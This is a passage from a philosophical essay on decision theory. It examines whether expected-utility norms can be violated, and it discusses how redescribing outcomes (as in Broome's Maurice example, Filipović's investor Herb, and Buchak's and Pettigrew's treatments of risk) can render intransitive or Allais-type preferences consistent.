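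Dreier concludes that "maximise your expected utility" is misleading as advice. If outcomes are sums of money, no utility function fits the preferences of someone who chooses A and D in the Allais problem, so she has nothing to maximise. Someone who chooses A and C, and whose other preferences also obey the axioms, has a utility function, but his preferences already maximise it, so he doesn't need the advice. Dreier instead proposes the norm "Attend to the Axioms!" It requires the person who chose A and D to change one of her two preferences, although the axioms don't determine which.

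One might object that Dreier's dilemma assumes the agent's preferences are complete, and that calculating expected utilities can help people whose preferences are not. The woman with the boat, for example, may have no preference between sailing and staying until she works out that sailing scores 110. Dreier could reply that if her utilities come from preferences she has already formed about simpler options, the calculation shows her which further preference would fit with them, and that this is a way of attending to the axioms.

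The axioms matter a great deal on this view because Dreier is sympathetic to David Hume's tradition. Humeans about practical rationality hold that no preference is irrational on its own. Someone can prefer bananas to cherries, or pain to pleasure, without making a mistake. Preferences are irrational only when they don't fit together. If theorists may split outcomes however they like, every combination of choices fits together, and a Humean has nothing left to criticise. To avoid this, Dreier proposed asking agents how they themselves distinguish the outcomes.

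### Norms that nobody can break

Many philosophers would go further and say that a norm must be possible to violate. Christine Korsgaard relied on a principle like this in a 1997 essay on the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. If we take a person's ends to be whatever she actually pursues, she can never fail to pursue them, so the rule cannot guide her. Korsgaard was criticizing a Humean account of action, but the argument extends easily to a utility function derived from whatever the agent does.

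Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, raised what seems to be the best objection to the principle itself. If the principle means that a norm applies only to agents who can themselves break it, then no norms of rationality would apply to a perfectly rational being, whose reasoning led only to correct action. That is odd, since we would expect such a being to meet the norms better than anyone else does.

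A weaker principle avoids the objection by requiring only that some possible conduct would count as a violation, whether or not the agent being assessed could engage in it. A person who never makes a mistake in arithmetic still adds correctly, because writing 13 for the sum of 7 and 5 would have been a mistake. The universal construction fails even this test, because no conduct by any possible agent violates a requirement to maximise *some* utility function over histories.

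Philosophers still disagree about how to state the principle and what supports it. *The Error Condition* (2019) accepts that norms depend on the possibility of error, but argues that earlier interpretations implicitly treat error as a perfection of an action, when it is an imperfection. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, considers the principle as a constraint on moral theories. It rejects the attempt to derive the principle from Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following, and looks for support in what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. That support may not extend to decision theory, because hardly anyone resents cyclic preferences among three fruits the way they resent betrayal.

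A narrower argument avoids these disputes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that normative decision theory is supposed to identify which option an agent ought to take. Every option maximises expected utility relative to some pair of probability and utility functions. Suppose the woman with the boat asks her friend whether to sail. If her choice only has to fit some such pair, both sailing and staying at home qualify, so her friend has no advice to give. This is a defect in a theory of choice, whatever one thinks about norms in general.

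### From a representation to an "ought"

The usual argument from the axioms to the norm that you should maximise expected utility relies on the representation theorem. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an introduction to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, sets out a tempting version of this argument, in which a utility function describes your behaviour if you follow the axioms, so you should have a utility function. It then asks why anyone should want to follow the axioms, and the money pump is one answer. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if everyone ought to obey the axioms, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to maximise expected utility.

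They imagine Jones, who has a glass of single malt whisky. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility of all his options, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences might still satisfy every axiom, because they might be identical to those of a puritan who maximises expected utility by pouring whisky away. The theorem would then assign Jones the puritan's utility function, even though he acted against his own desires.

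Something can be represented as a thing it is not. Meacham and Weisberg note that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow because it derives them only from his preferences.

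One could reply that Holmes's condition is impossible because a person's preferences determine his desires. Meacham and Weisberg accept that someone might hold this view, but the theorem does not prove it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that when an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe what the agent believes and desires. They argue that if this premise is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it, since nobody has encountered an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. If it is a definition of "belief" and "desire", then any agent who has beliefs and desires in that sense already maximises expected utility, so telling the agent to do so is pointless.

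A defender who claims only that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility is in effect claiming that they ought to obey the axioms, which the argument assumed from the start.

Here Meacham and Weisberg come close to Dreier, though they draw a different conclusion. Dreier accepts that utilities are constructed out of preferences, so he puts the norm in the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg think utilities measure how strongly a person desires things, so someone can fail to maximise them. On their view, Jones is irrational. On Dreier's, the case cannot arise as they describe it, because Jones's preference for pouring the whisky away gives pouring the higher utility. It is difficult to choose between these views, but neither can use the history-matching function as a standard. The function leaves Dreier with no axiom that the agent's choices could break, and it doesn't measure anything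 that Meacham and Weisberg would recognise as desire.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* also justifies the norm, but without the theorem. It takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds on dominance, roughly the principle that one should prefer an option that turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. This approach needs utilities that do not simply come from the choices being assessed. Anyone using the sharpshooter function here would have to claim that the trader really values yes-yes-yes above every other history, and that claim could be false.

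### What a description can do

Defenders of the construction reply that they offered it as a description, never as a standard. The opponent who brought up the sneeze made this point himself. He was answering the claim that human behaviour does not conform to any utility function. He called his counterexample trivial, but a trivial counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. "People don't have utility functions" is false unless the speaker specifies what the functions range over. The Allais choices show only that many people have no utility function over sums of money.

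The defence fails when a description is used as a standard, so Kennaway and Dreier are right when the purpose is to judge. In the discussion beneath *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, one participant said that reforming human beings to be rational was hopeless, but that it was still useful to imagine how a rational being would deal with things. Another replied that no reforming was needed, since one can model even irrational agents with a utility function. But the first participant was asking whether people choose as they should. Fitting a utility function to their choices doesn't show whether they do, because one would fit equally well if they chose as badly as possible.

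Utility functions can still be useful for prediction, as Kennaway's opponents say, even though he is right that a guarantee that every agent can be given one doesn't help. An economist who expects people to have fairly simple utility functions over a fixed list of goods can make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The two sides engage each other more on interpretation. Kennaway's opponent argued that to help a person get what he wants, we must model him as wanting something. Kennaway answered that people want many things, some of which conflict. A dieter who eats the cake and regrets it wanted both the cake and the diet. The dieter's history-matching function gives 1 to eating the cake, so a friend who relied on it would conclude that he had got what he wanted. *puzzles for some* makes a similar point about a person who may accept one gamble and then refuse another that is strictly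 better. The essay grants that some pair of probability and utility functions would recover these choices, but argues that we need not interpret them as expressing an attitude to expected payoffs.

The defenders are right, though, that an interpreter should not call a person incoherent as soon as one list of outcomes fails to make sense of her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. The saving is $10 both times. Perhaps these shoppers enjoy a bargain for its own sake, and 20% off feels like one while less than half a per cent does not. Meacham and Weisberg are wary of such explanations, because if we count every impulse and habit as part of utility, utility becomes merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out". But this one might be true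 of a particular shopper, and we can look for evidence. If she enjoys large discounts for their own sake, she should also seek them out when she doesn't have to drive anywhere.

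## Redescribing outcomes, and Broome's limits on it

The bargain hunter's choices fit a utility function once a large discount counts as part of what she gets. This explanation adds only one fact to the outcome, not a complete history, and a shopper might really care about that fact. The philosopher John Broome noticed that additions like this can leave expected utility theory as empty as Dewey's construction does. He presented the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and used it to argue against Hume's followers in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993).

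### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who has to choose between two ways of spending a holiday. If the options are home and Rome, he stays at home, because visiting cities bores him. If they are Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But if they are mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks that staying at home would be cowardly. Writing H, R and M for the three holidays, his preferences are

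H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H.

Maurice's preferences form the same cycle as the fruit trader's, but he can explain them. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, finds it hard to call him irrational and observes that similar cases are easy to produce. They require only a consideration that matters in some comparisons and not in others. Cowardice matters to Maurice when he compares home with the mountains, but not when he compares Rome with them, because he sees choosing Rome as cultured. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When offered only the two apples, she politely takes the small one and leaves the large one for her host.

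Maurice can answer the charge of intransitivity by saying that "home" is two outcomes. Let Hᵣ be staying at home having turned down Rome, and Hₘ be staying at home having turned down mountaineering. Only the second is cowardly. His preferences are then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent them. He makes the same three choices as before, but they no longer form a cycle.

But splitting outcomes this way also makes preferences transitive for people with much worse explanations than Maurice's. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative, and of buying Volkswagen when Renault is. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb can rank the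 first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences are then transitive.

Suppose every outcome may include the menu from which the agent chose it. Then no outcome appears on more than one menu, so any set of choices is transitive, as with the trader's six fruit outcomes. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of strict preference. If the ten options are the outcomes, only 3,628,800 of these patterns are transitive. If each option counts as a different outcome on each menu, there are 90 outcomes, and transitivity rules out none of the patterns. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

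### Disappointment and unfairness

Redescription can also reconcile choices that violate independence with expected utility theory, often by adding just one outcome. The usual choices in the Allais problem, A over B and D over C, contradict each other only if winning nothing has the same utility in every lottery. But someone who draws the losing ticket in B has passed up a certain million and may be bitterly disappointed, while someone who draws a losing ticket in D would most likely have won nothing with C either.

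Suppose that 5 million has a utility of 100 for her, 1 million has 90, and an ordinary nothing has 0. Without disappointment, B has an expected utility of

0.10 × 100 + 0.89 × 90 + 0.01 × 0 = 90.1,

which beats the 90 she would get from A. If nothing with disappointment has a utility of −20, B falls to 89.9 and she should choose A. The other two lotteries stay as they were, with 9.9 for C and 10 for D, so she should also choose D. Any utility below −10 for the disappointing outcome would have been enough.

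This repair is more modest than giving each lottery its own set of outcomes, and her utility function still has implications for her other choices. Suppose B's chance of nothing were only 0.5% and its chance of 1 million were 89.5%. Its expected utility would be 90.45 with the same utilities, so she should now choose it over the certain million. If she refuses, either the disappointment is worse than we supposed or something other than disappointment is influencing her.

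The economist Peter Diamond produced a case in 1967 that concerns fairness. Ann and Bob both need a medicine, equally badly, and there is one dose. Whoever hands it out has no favourite, and so is indifferent between Ann getting it (a) and Bob getting it (b). Independence lets us mix the same thing into both sides of this comparison. If we mix in an even chance of a, we find that the person must also be indifferent between

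½a + ½a and ½a + ½b.

The first option is to give the dose to Ann, and the second is to toss a coin for it. Many people think the toss is better because it is fairer, but independence rules out that preference.

They can reply that "Ann gets the dose" leaves out how she got it. If Ann gets it without a toss, Bob never had a chance, and that is a worse outcome than Ann getting it by luck. If the unfair outcome has a utility of 0.8 and each result of the toss has a utility of 1, then tossing has an expected utility of 1 and handing the dose to Ann has 0.8. Broome's theory of fairness supports this reply. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that the theory concerns people's claims to a good, and that when the claims are equally strong, it reduces to the principle of treating equal claims equally.

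Once unfairness belongs to the outcome, the derivation from independence fails, because giving the dose straight to Ann no longer produces the same outcome as Ann winning the toss. To apply the axiom again, we would need an option that gives "Ann wins a fair toss" for certain. There is no such option, since a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. (Savage's theory requires preferences over impossible options of much the same kind, which he called constant acts.)

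### What transitivity still requires of Maurice

Transitivity still constrains Maurice. He now has four outcomes, which make six pairs. His three choices cover three of the pairs, and transitivity then requires him to prefer Hᵣ to M, R to Hₘ, and Hᵣ to Hₘ. The last of these is a preference between two ways of being at home, and he can never act on it because no choice offers both. If he stays at home, he gets Hₘ when the alternative was the mountains and Hᵣ when it was Rome.

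A preference is practical if the agent could be offered the two options together, and non-practical otherwise. Perhaps a friend could make Maurice's non-practical preference practical by asking which invitation he would like to receive, Rome or the mountains, given that he may stay at home in either case. But if Maurice asks for the Rome invitation to avoid being invited to the mountains, he has already turned the mountains down. If that was cowardly, it spoils his staying at home much as refusing an actual invitation would.

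How much transitivity requires depends on how many outcomes Maurice splits. Suppose he splits Rome and mountaineering as well, so that Rₕ is going to Rome having turned down home, Mᵣ is mountaineering having turned down Rome, and so on. His practical preferences are

Hᵣ ≻ Rₕ, Rₘ ≻ Mᵣ and Mₕ ≻ Hₘ.

These have no outcome in common, so transitivity doesn't commit him to any particular further preference. But now suppose that he doesn't care what he turned down, and is indifferent between the two versions of each holiday. Writing ∼ for indifference, we get

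Hᵣ ≻ Rₕ ∼ Rₘ ≻ Mᵣ ∼ Mₕ ≻ Hₘ ∼ Hᵣ,

which makes Hᵣ strictly better than itself. So he can choose in a cycle and satisfy transitivity, but only if he cares, for at least one of the holidays, what he turned down to get it.

Transitivity therefore excludes cyclic practical preferences only when they are combined with indifference to what one turned down. An observer who sees only Maurice's choices can't tell whether he violates transitivity, because the indifference concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody can offer him.

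### The argument against the moderate Humean

Dreier's Humean, who criticises preferences only for failing to fit together, is what Broome calls a moderate Humean. An extreme Humean doesn't criticise them even for that. Both agree with Hume that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, and his argument has five steps:

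1. Cyclic practical preferences are compatible with transitivity unless the agent is indifferent to what it turned down.
2. Transitivity can therefore constrain practical preferences only if rationality sometimes requires this indifference.
3. If rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, then preferring one of them is irrational, whatever else the agent prefers.
4. A Humean denies that any single preference is irrational.
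5. A Humean must therefore accept that transitivity doesn't constrain practical preferences.

We reached the first step by splitting all of Maurice's holidays. The second step might seem to overlook a simpler remedy, forbidding the split. If being at home is one outcome whatever Maurice turned down, his preferences are cyclic again, and we haven't had to say what he should be indifferent to.

According to Filipović, Broome limits this remedy with two rules that he regards as essentially the same. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Under the requirement of indifference, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ by a justifier. If Hᵣ and Hₘ don't differ by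 a justifier, they are one outcome under the first rule and two equally ranked outcomes under the second, and Maurice's preferences are intransitive under either rule.

A Humean might still prefer the first rule because it doesn't prohibit any preference. If there is only one outcome, there is nothing for Maurice to prefer to it. But she can't apply the rule without first deciding which preferences would be rational, and she holds that they all are, so the rule would permit her every split. She needs a way of counting outcomes that doesn't rely on judgments about rational preference, and Dreier tries to supply one by suggesting that we ask the agent.

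The third and fourth steps seem hard to reject. It would be strange to allow someone to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, but not allow them to prefer one quiet evening at home to another.

The problem also affects a second constraint that, Broome notes, moderate Humeans recognise, which comes from Hume himself and concerns means and ends. Suppose a train will get you to a wedding on time and a bus will make you late. If you prefer to be on time, and have no preference between trains and buses for their own sake, preferring the bus is irrational. But if any preference is permissible, you may prefer buses for their own sake, and then taking the bus isn't a mistake. A Humean can fault you for taking it only if she knows that you have no such preference, and your choice alone doesn't show that.

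Broome concludes that nobody can be a moderate Humean, and that one must either let rationality permit everything or admit that some preferences are irrational on their own. This is a little stronger than the five steps establish. Suppose Maurice ranks his holidays Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ and also prefers Hₘ to Hᵣ. These four preferences form a cycle. Dividing the outcome of staying home by what he turned down won't remove it, because the outcomes already contain that information. A moderate Humean can say that this set is irrational while accepting each of its members, but she can't find fault with any set made up entirely of practical preferences.

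Whether the moderate Humean has lost anything important depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, it is difficult to see how Maurice could have one between Hᵣ and Hₘ, which he can't choose between, and the remaining constraint has nothing to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports that most philosophers instead treat preferences as judgments about which option is more desirable, judgments that explain choices but aren't identical with them. On this view, Maurice can judge that an evening at home would be more pleasant if he hadn't shirked the mountains. The moderate Humean can therefore still criticise people, though she has to ask about their judgments as well as observe their choices.

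### Which differences justify a preference

Broome gives up the Humean view. He thinks a difference justifies a preference when it affects how good the outcome is. If staying at home really is cowardly when one could have gone mountaineering, Hₘ is worse than Hᵣ, and Maurice may rank them differently. If it isn't cowardly, this defence fails, however strongly he believes it is.

The encyclopedia entry describes a case that Broome's test handles well, in which someone compares three cars. Speed seems most important when she compares the first with the second, safety when she compares the second with the third, and beauty when she compares the first with the third, so her preferences may form a cycle. Broome would say that if the comparison changes what she would be getting, the description of the outcome should include that change. But noticing a car's speed doesn't make the car faster or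 safer, so her cycle remains and she should revise one of her preferences. Maurice's case is different because turning down the mountains does change what he would be getting if he spent the evening at home.

The test gives a less clear answer when the rejected option only changes how a person feels. Filipović alters the example so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. Maurice finds it silly to turn down real mountains and then watch them on television, so he goes mountaineering. If he may count "home and feeling silly" as a separate outcome, Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen shouldn't also distinguish an outcome, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. Filipović thinks Broome would need a list of the feelings that rationality allows.

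Broome could perhaps do without a list by saying that any unpleasant feeling makes an outcome worse, provided the person will actually have it. Herb could then split his outcomes if owning Fiat shares would torment him whenever he remembered the Volkswagen shares, but not if he felt nothing after the purchase. He would also have to stop saying that he cares only about his return, because the return on Fiat doesn't depend on what else was for sale. But someone with enough peculiar feelings could justify any cycle. Anyone who thinks that such a person would still be irrational has to say which feelings don't count, and so needs Filipović's list after all.

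Filipović also suspects that Broome's rule is circular. Under the rule, we decide whether Maurice's preference is rational by asking whether feeling silly changes the value of staying at home. But Filipović argues that we can't tell whether it does until we know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two evenings as different. This is a serious problem for a decision theorist who has no view about what is good apart from what people may rationally prefer, because she can't use the rule. It is less serious for Broome, who wants an account of goodness anyway.

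So Broome's version of decision theory does depend on a theory of the good, but only on the part that identifies which differences never matter. Some of these differences are easy to identify. Few people would say that Maurice's evening at home is better because the invitation he declined came in a blue envelope. Broome's version doesn't depend on how bad cowardice is, or on whether a brave man should prefer Rome to the mountains.

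How much a limited permission to split outcomes weakens the theory depends on the number of options. Suppose that cowardice is the only justifier, so that home splits into two outcomes according to whether Maurice turned down mountaineering, and nothing else splits. With three holidays, transitivity then rules out none of the 8 patterns of practical preference, because the four outcomes form a chain and each link can point either way. With ten holidays, the exception hardly weakens the theory. The 44 pairs other than home and mountaineering can be arranged without a cycle in 10! − 9! ways, and the remaining pair can go either way. Transitivity therefore permits 6,531,840 patterns out of 35 trillion, or about one in 5 million, compared with one in 10 million if home doesn't split.

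The requirement of indifference also leaves open which way a justified preference should go. Consider someone with the reverse of Maurice's cycle, who prefers home to mountaineering, mountaineering to Rome, and Rome to home. Once staying home is split into two outcomes, his preferences are transitive only if he ranks the cowardly evening at home above the innocent one. To say that cowardice can excuse Maurice but not this man, we have to add that cowardice makes an outcome worse and that people should not prefer what is worse. That would exclude one of the 8 patterns, but it moves further from Hume.

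Disagreements about what is good matter most in the cases that made people doubt the axioms to begin with. One candidate for a requirement of indifference is Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once we take it as given that something happens, the chance it had of happening should make no practical difference. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, ask whether rationality requires it. They prove that if it does, then the expected utility formula for lotteries follows. (The proof also uses the Principal Principle, which says roughly that one's confidence in an event should match its known chance.)

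This illustrates Broome's point, since a requirement to ignore one kind of difference restores the formula. But the same requirement also rules out the preference of the person who tosses a coin between Ann and Bob, because it forbids caring, when Ann gets the dose, whether Bob had a chance of getting it. Someone who shares Broome's view of fairness will therefore reject Chance Neutrality and have to look for a weaker requirement.

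Filipović's last worry is that if feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice must ignore something he cares about in order to be transitive, and it isn't clear what he would gain. A money pump won't persuade him, because he has the same answer to it as a trader who cares what he turned down. Broome answers that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", just as it is of "longer than". Filipović replies that a logical truth about goodness would govern what Maurice should believe about his options, but that a further argument is needed to show that it also governs what he should prefer.

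He also points out that what counts as cowardly varies between societies, so two people with the same preferences and reasons could differ in rationality because of where they live. He proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. Herb would be irrational, because he is investing money and wants only a return. Maurice would be rational but have intransitive preferences, so he would have no utility function over his three holidays.

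## Letting the agent's own description of outcomes decide

Filipović would leave Maurice with a cycle and no utility function, and Broome would ask whether turning down the mountains really is cowardly. Neither asks Maurice, who knows what he took himself to be choosing between. Several philosophers think his view of the options should settle how many outcomes there are.

We can't call someone's choices inconsistent without knowing what they were trying to do or what they thought was on offer, and we can't learn either from the choices alone. Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that choices cannot contradict each other the way statements can. Suppose an acquaintance invites you in for tea, and you accept instead of going home. If he had offered you tea or cocaine, you might well have gone home. Adding an option you didn't want would then have reversed your choice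 between the other two, which many decision theorists would call inconsistent. But you would have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine, and that could be your reason for going home.

Broome gets this outside information from a theory of what is good. Dreier gets it from the agent.

### Dreier's question

Dreier thinks Broome's remedy is too strict, because Maurice can rationally hold his preferences if he has reasons for them. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how the two options relate. If so, staying at home counts as two outcomes for him. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is choosing among three outcomes and his preferences are irrational.

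Besides saying yes, Maurice must have the three non-practical preferences that transitivity requires once home is split, such as preferring Hᵣ (home, having turned down Rome) to mountaineering. Dreier argues that people can know such preferences by imagining the options. Maurice can picture an evening at home that involves no cowardice and compare it with a day of mountaineering. Three such comparisons have eight possible sets of strict answers, and only one set fits his choices, so he would have a one in eight chance of passing if he answered by tossing coins.

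Any pattern of choices is still acceptable if the agent gives the right answers, and Filipović objects that Herb the investor can give them. Herb can sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" both to Volkswagen and to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Filipović thinks this answer makes Herb's investments look no less circular.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that Dreier's question can also rule out reasonable preferences. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. An evening at home is the same to her whatever she turned down, so she doesn't prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering and fails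 the test that Maurice passes, even though her choices seem just as reasonable as his.

Dreier could reply that we asked her about the wrong holiday. If we split Rome instead of home, writing Rₘ for Rome having turned down mountaineering and Rₕ for Rome having turned down home, her preferences are

Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ,

and she will presumably confirm that she prefers Rome without homesickness to home. Mamou anticipates a reply of this kind and objects that people would then have to check every preference that depends on what they turned down before they could claim to be rational. Three holidays give six outcomes and 12 pairs that nobody could offer. Ten holidays give 3,960 such pairs. Most of them will differ only in ways that Mauricette doesn't care about, and she could skip those, but only if we already know what she cares about.

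### What a description leaves out

Mamou thinks that decision theorists assume they know what the agent cares about whenever they write down a decision problem. A textbook might ask you to choose between bets on the colour of a ball from an urn, with sums of money as the outcomes. This assumes that you don't enjoy looking at red balls. If you did, the colour would belong in the outcomes too. Mamou says that anyone who describes a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about that bears on the choice, and calls this the relevance claim.

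On this view, Maurice may give us the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but he can't claim that both capture all he cares about and no more. His preferences are intransitive on the first description but not on the second, and decision theory doesn't determine which he should give. Mamou therefore thinks that Broome has not refuted the moderate Humean, who asked only for consistency relative to a description.

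An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates how much depends on the way outcomes are described. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die to the certainty that 400 die. The two problems are identical in the numbers of living and dead. Mamou points out that calling these people inconsistent assumes they care only about those numbers. I doubt many of them would claim afterwards to value a person "saved" differently from a person who doesn't die, but what they would say doesn't follow from the axioms.

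Mamou concludes that we still have to ask which description Maurice was evaluating, even in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns a value to an option described at any level of detail. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of "Maurice stays at home" is the average of the values of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the innocent evening at home is worth 3 to him, Rome 2, mountaineering 1 and the cowardly evening 0. If the two evenings are equally likely, staying at home is worth 1.5, so Maurice should prefer Rome to home and home to mountaineering. He chooses the opposite both times, because he knows what else is on offer and therefore which evening at home he would be having.

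Mamou would leave that question to a separate theory of representation, which would determine how to describe a decision before we apply decision theory. If one theory did both jobs, he argues, we couldn't tell whether someone had reasoned badly or had only described the problem badly. Filipović replies that if the separate theory accepts the agent's own description, Herb will say that it matters to him what else was for sale, and he will have his four outcomes. If it rejects Herb's description, the theory alone settles what the outcomes are, and the relevance claim contributes nothing. Mamou admits that an argument against Hume could succeed at this earlier stage. That is a large concession, because Broome could raise his objection there.

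### Properties that people care about

Philip Pettit concluded in 1991 that decision theory can't stand on its own. As Mamou explains his view, people want an option because of the properties they think it has. Going to a film tonight attracts John because he wants to see it, but puts him off because it would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. On this view, two outcomes differ for John when they differ in a property that matters to him. Seeing the film while his mother is away is a different outcome from seeing it while she waits at home, but the colour of the cinema's carpet makes no difference. Pettit thinks we have to draw on our everyday understanding of people to identify these properties, a step Mamou finds unsupported.

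Filipović shows that we can't exclude Herb just by refusing to count "bought when Volkswagen was available" as a property of his shares, on the grounds that it only describes the menu. Herb could say instead that when he compares Italian shares with German ones, he thinks of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War and expects the Italian shares to do worse. He would then be citing history, but he would still value Fiat differently in different comparisons.

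Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also takes outcomes to capture what is relevant to the agent's choice or what the agent cares about. But Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to every outcome described in such detail. Suppose you drink from a mug because you want coffee. A decision theorist may need to describe your choice as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when you aren't late, with enough left for your flatmate, but it would be odd to say that you desired exactly that. Thoma therefore treats the preferences in the theory as summaries of how people choose, which can help us work out the broader desires behind their choices. Thoma's only requirement about the agent's mind is that the description of the options fit what the agent believes about them.

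If Thoma is right, Dreier's question is harder to answer than it looks. Maurice can tell us that he hates being a coward, but he may never have had a preference between mountaineering and an evening at home after turning down Rome. He would then have to make up an answer when we ask.

### Refusing to split

Filipović thinks that every proposal of this kind faces the same dilemma. Suppose the interests that determine how the agent ranks outcomes also determine what counts as an outcome. Someone with cyclic preferences values at least one thing differently in different comparisons, usually for some reason, and that reason will also justify splitting the thing into separate outcomes, which removes the cycle. If something else determines what counts as an outcome, we need a theory about which of the agent's interests to ignore, and rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency.

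His own proposal to stop splitting outcomes needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. He takes an outcome to be something that a person could choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 can still be different outcomes, because the difference between them doesn't depend on the alternatives. Maurice's two evenings at home count as the same outcome, since they differ only in what else he could have chosen. Money pumps then work again, because dealers trade in goods described in this way.

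Maurice needn't choose in circles even if his preferences are cyclic. If he finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered and stop. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and a dealer can't get a satisficer to keep trading around the cycle. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of axiom violations, in which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found no evidence that the people who violated the axioms had been money-pumped.

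We would still need to know where transitivity applies. Filipović applies it to Herb because Herb is investing only for the return, but that is partly a fact about what Herb wants. If Herb said that he also wanted to avoid buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, it would be unclear why his investments should be treated differently from Maurice's holidays. Filipović could follow Gigerenzer, who judges rules of choice by how well they perform in a given environment. There is an obvious measure of performance for shares, but it is hard to think of one for holidays that doesn't depend on what Maurice cares about.

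### Rhoda's coin toss

The dispute between Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew is about a person who seems to break independence for a sensible reason. In Buchak's theory, an agent has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, she adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting that outcome or a better one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

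Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, discusses a woman called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². A coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth

0 + r(0.5) × 100 = 0.25 × 100 = 25

to her, though its expected utility is 50. She can also make the Allais choices. If nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 50 and 100, then lottery A is worth 50 to her and B is worth 0.99² × 50 + 0.10² × 50, or about 49.5. C is worth 0.11² × 50, or about 0.6, and D is worth 0.10² × 100 = 1. So she chooses A and D, and "nothing" has the same utility for her in every lottery.

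Pettigrew argues that Rhoda maximises expected utility after all. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he attaches utilities to pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the act that led to it. He gets the utility of a pair by multiplying the outcome's ordinary utility by a factor that depends on its place in the gamble. For the better result of the toss, the factor is r(0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. For the worse result, it is (r(1) − r(0.5))/0.5 = 1.5. Winning 100 by a coin toss therefore has a utility of 50, and losing has a utility of 1.5 × 0 = 0. The expected utility of the toss is

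0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25,

which is the value that Rhoda gives it.

He also offers an explanation of the factors. A cautious person values a prize won on the toss less than a guaranteed gift of the same prize, because she knows she was lucky to win it. If she loses, she values what she gets more than a guaranteed gift of the same thing, because she at least had a chance of something better. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) concludes that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can.

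This may seem too easy, because once each outcome belongs to only one act, we can rewrite any valuation of acts as an expectation. Let V be any rule that gives each act a number. Assign the utility V(f) to every outcome of act f. Since the probabilities of those outcomes add up to 1, the expected utility of f is

Σ p(s) × V(f) = V(f).

We can assign 25 to both winning and losing Rhoda's toss. For someone who values bets by the number of letters in their names, we can assign 3 to both results of a bet called "red" and 5 to both results of one called "black". The probabilities make no difference because both results of each bet have the same number, so we could equally say that Rhoda is certain the coin will land heads. If we keep the coin fair, any two numbers that average 25 will work for Rhoda, including −100 and 150.

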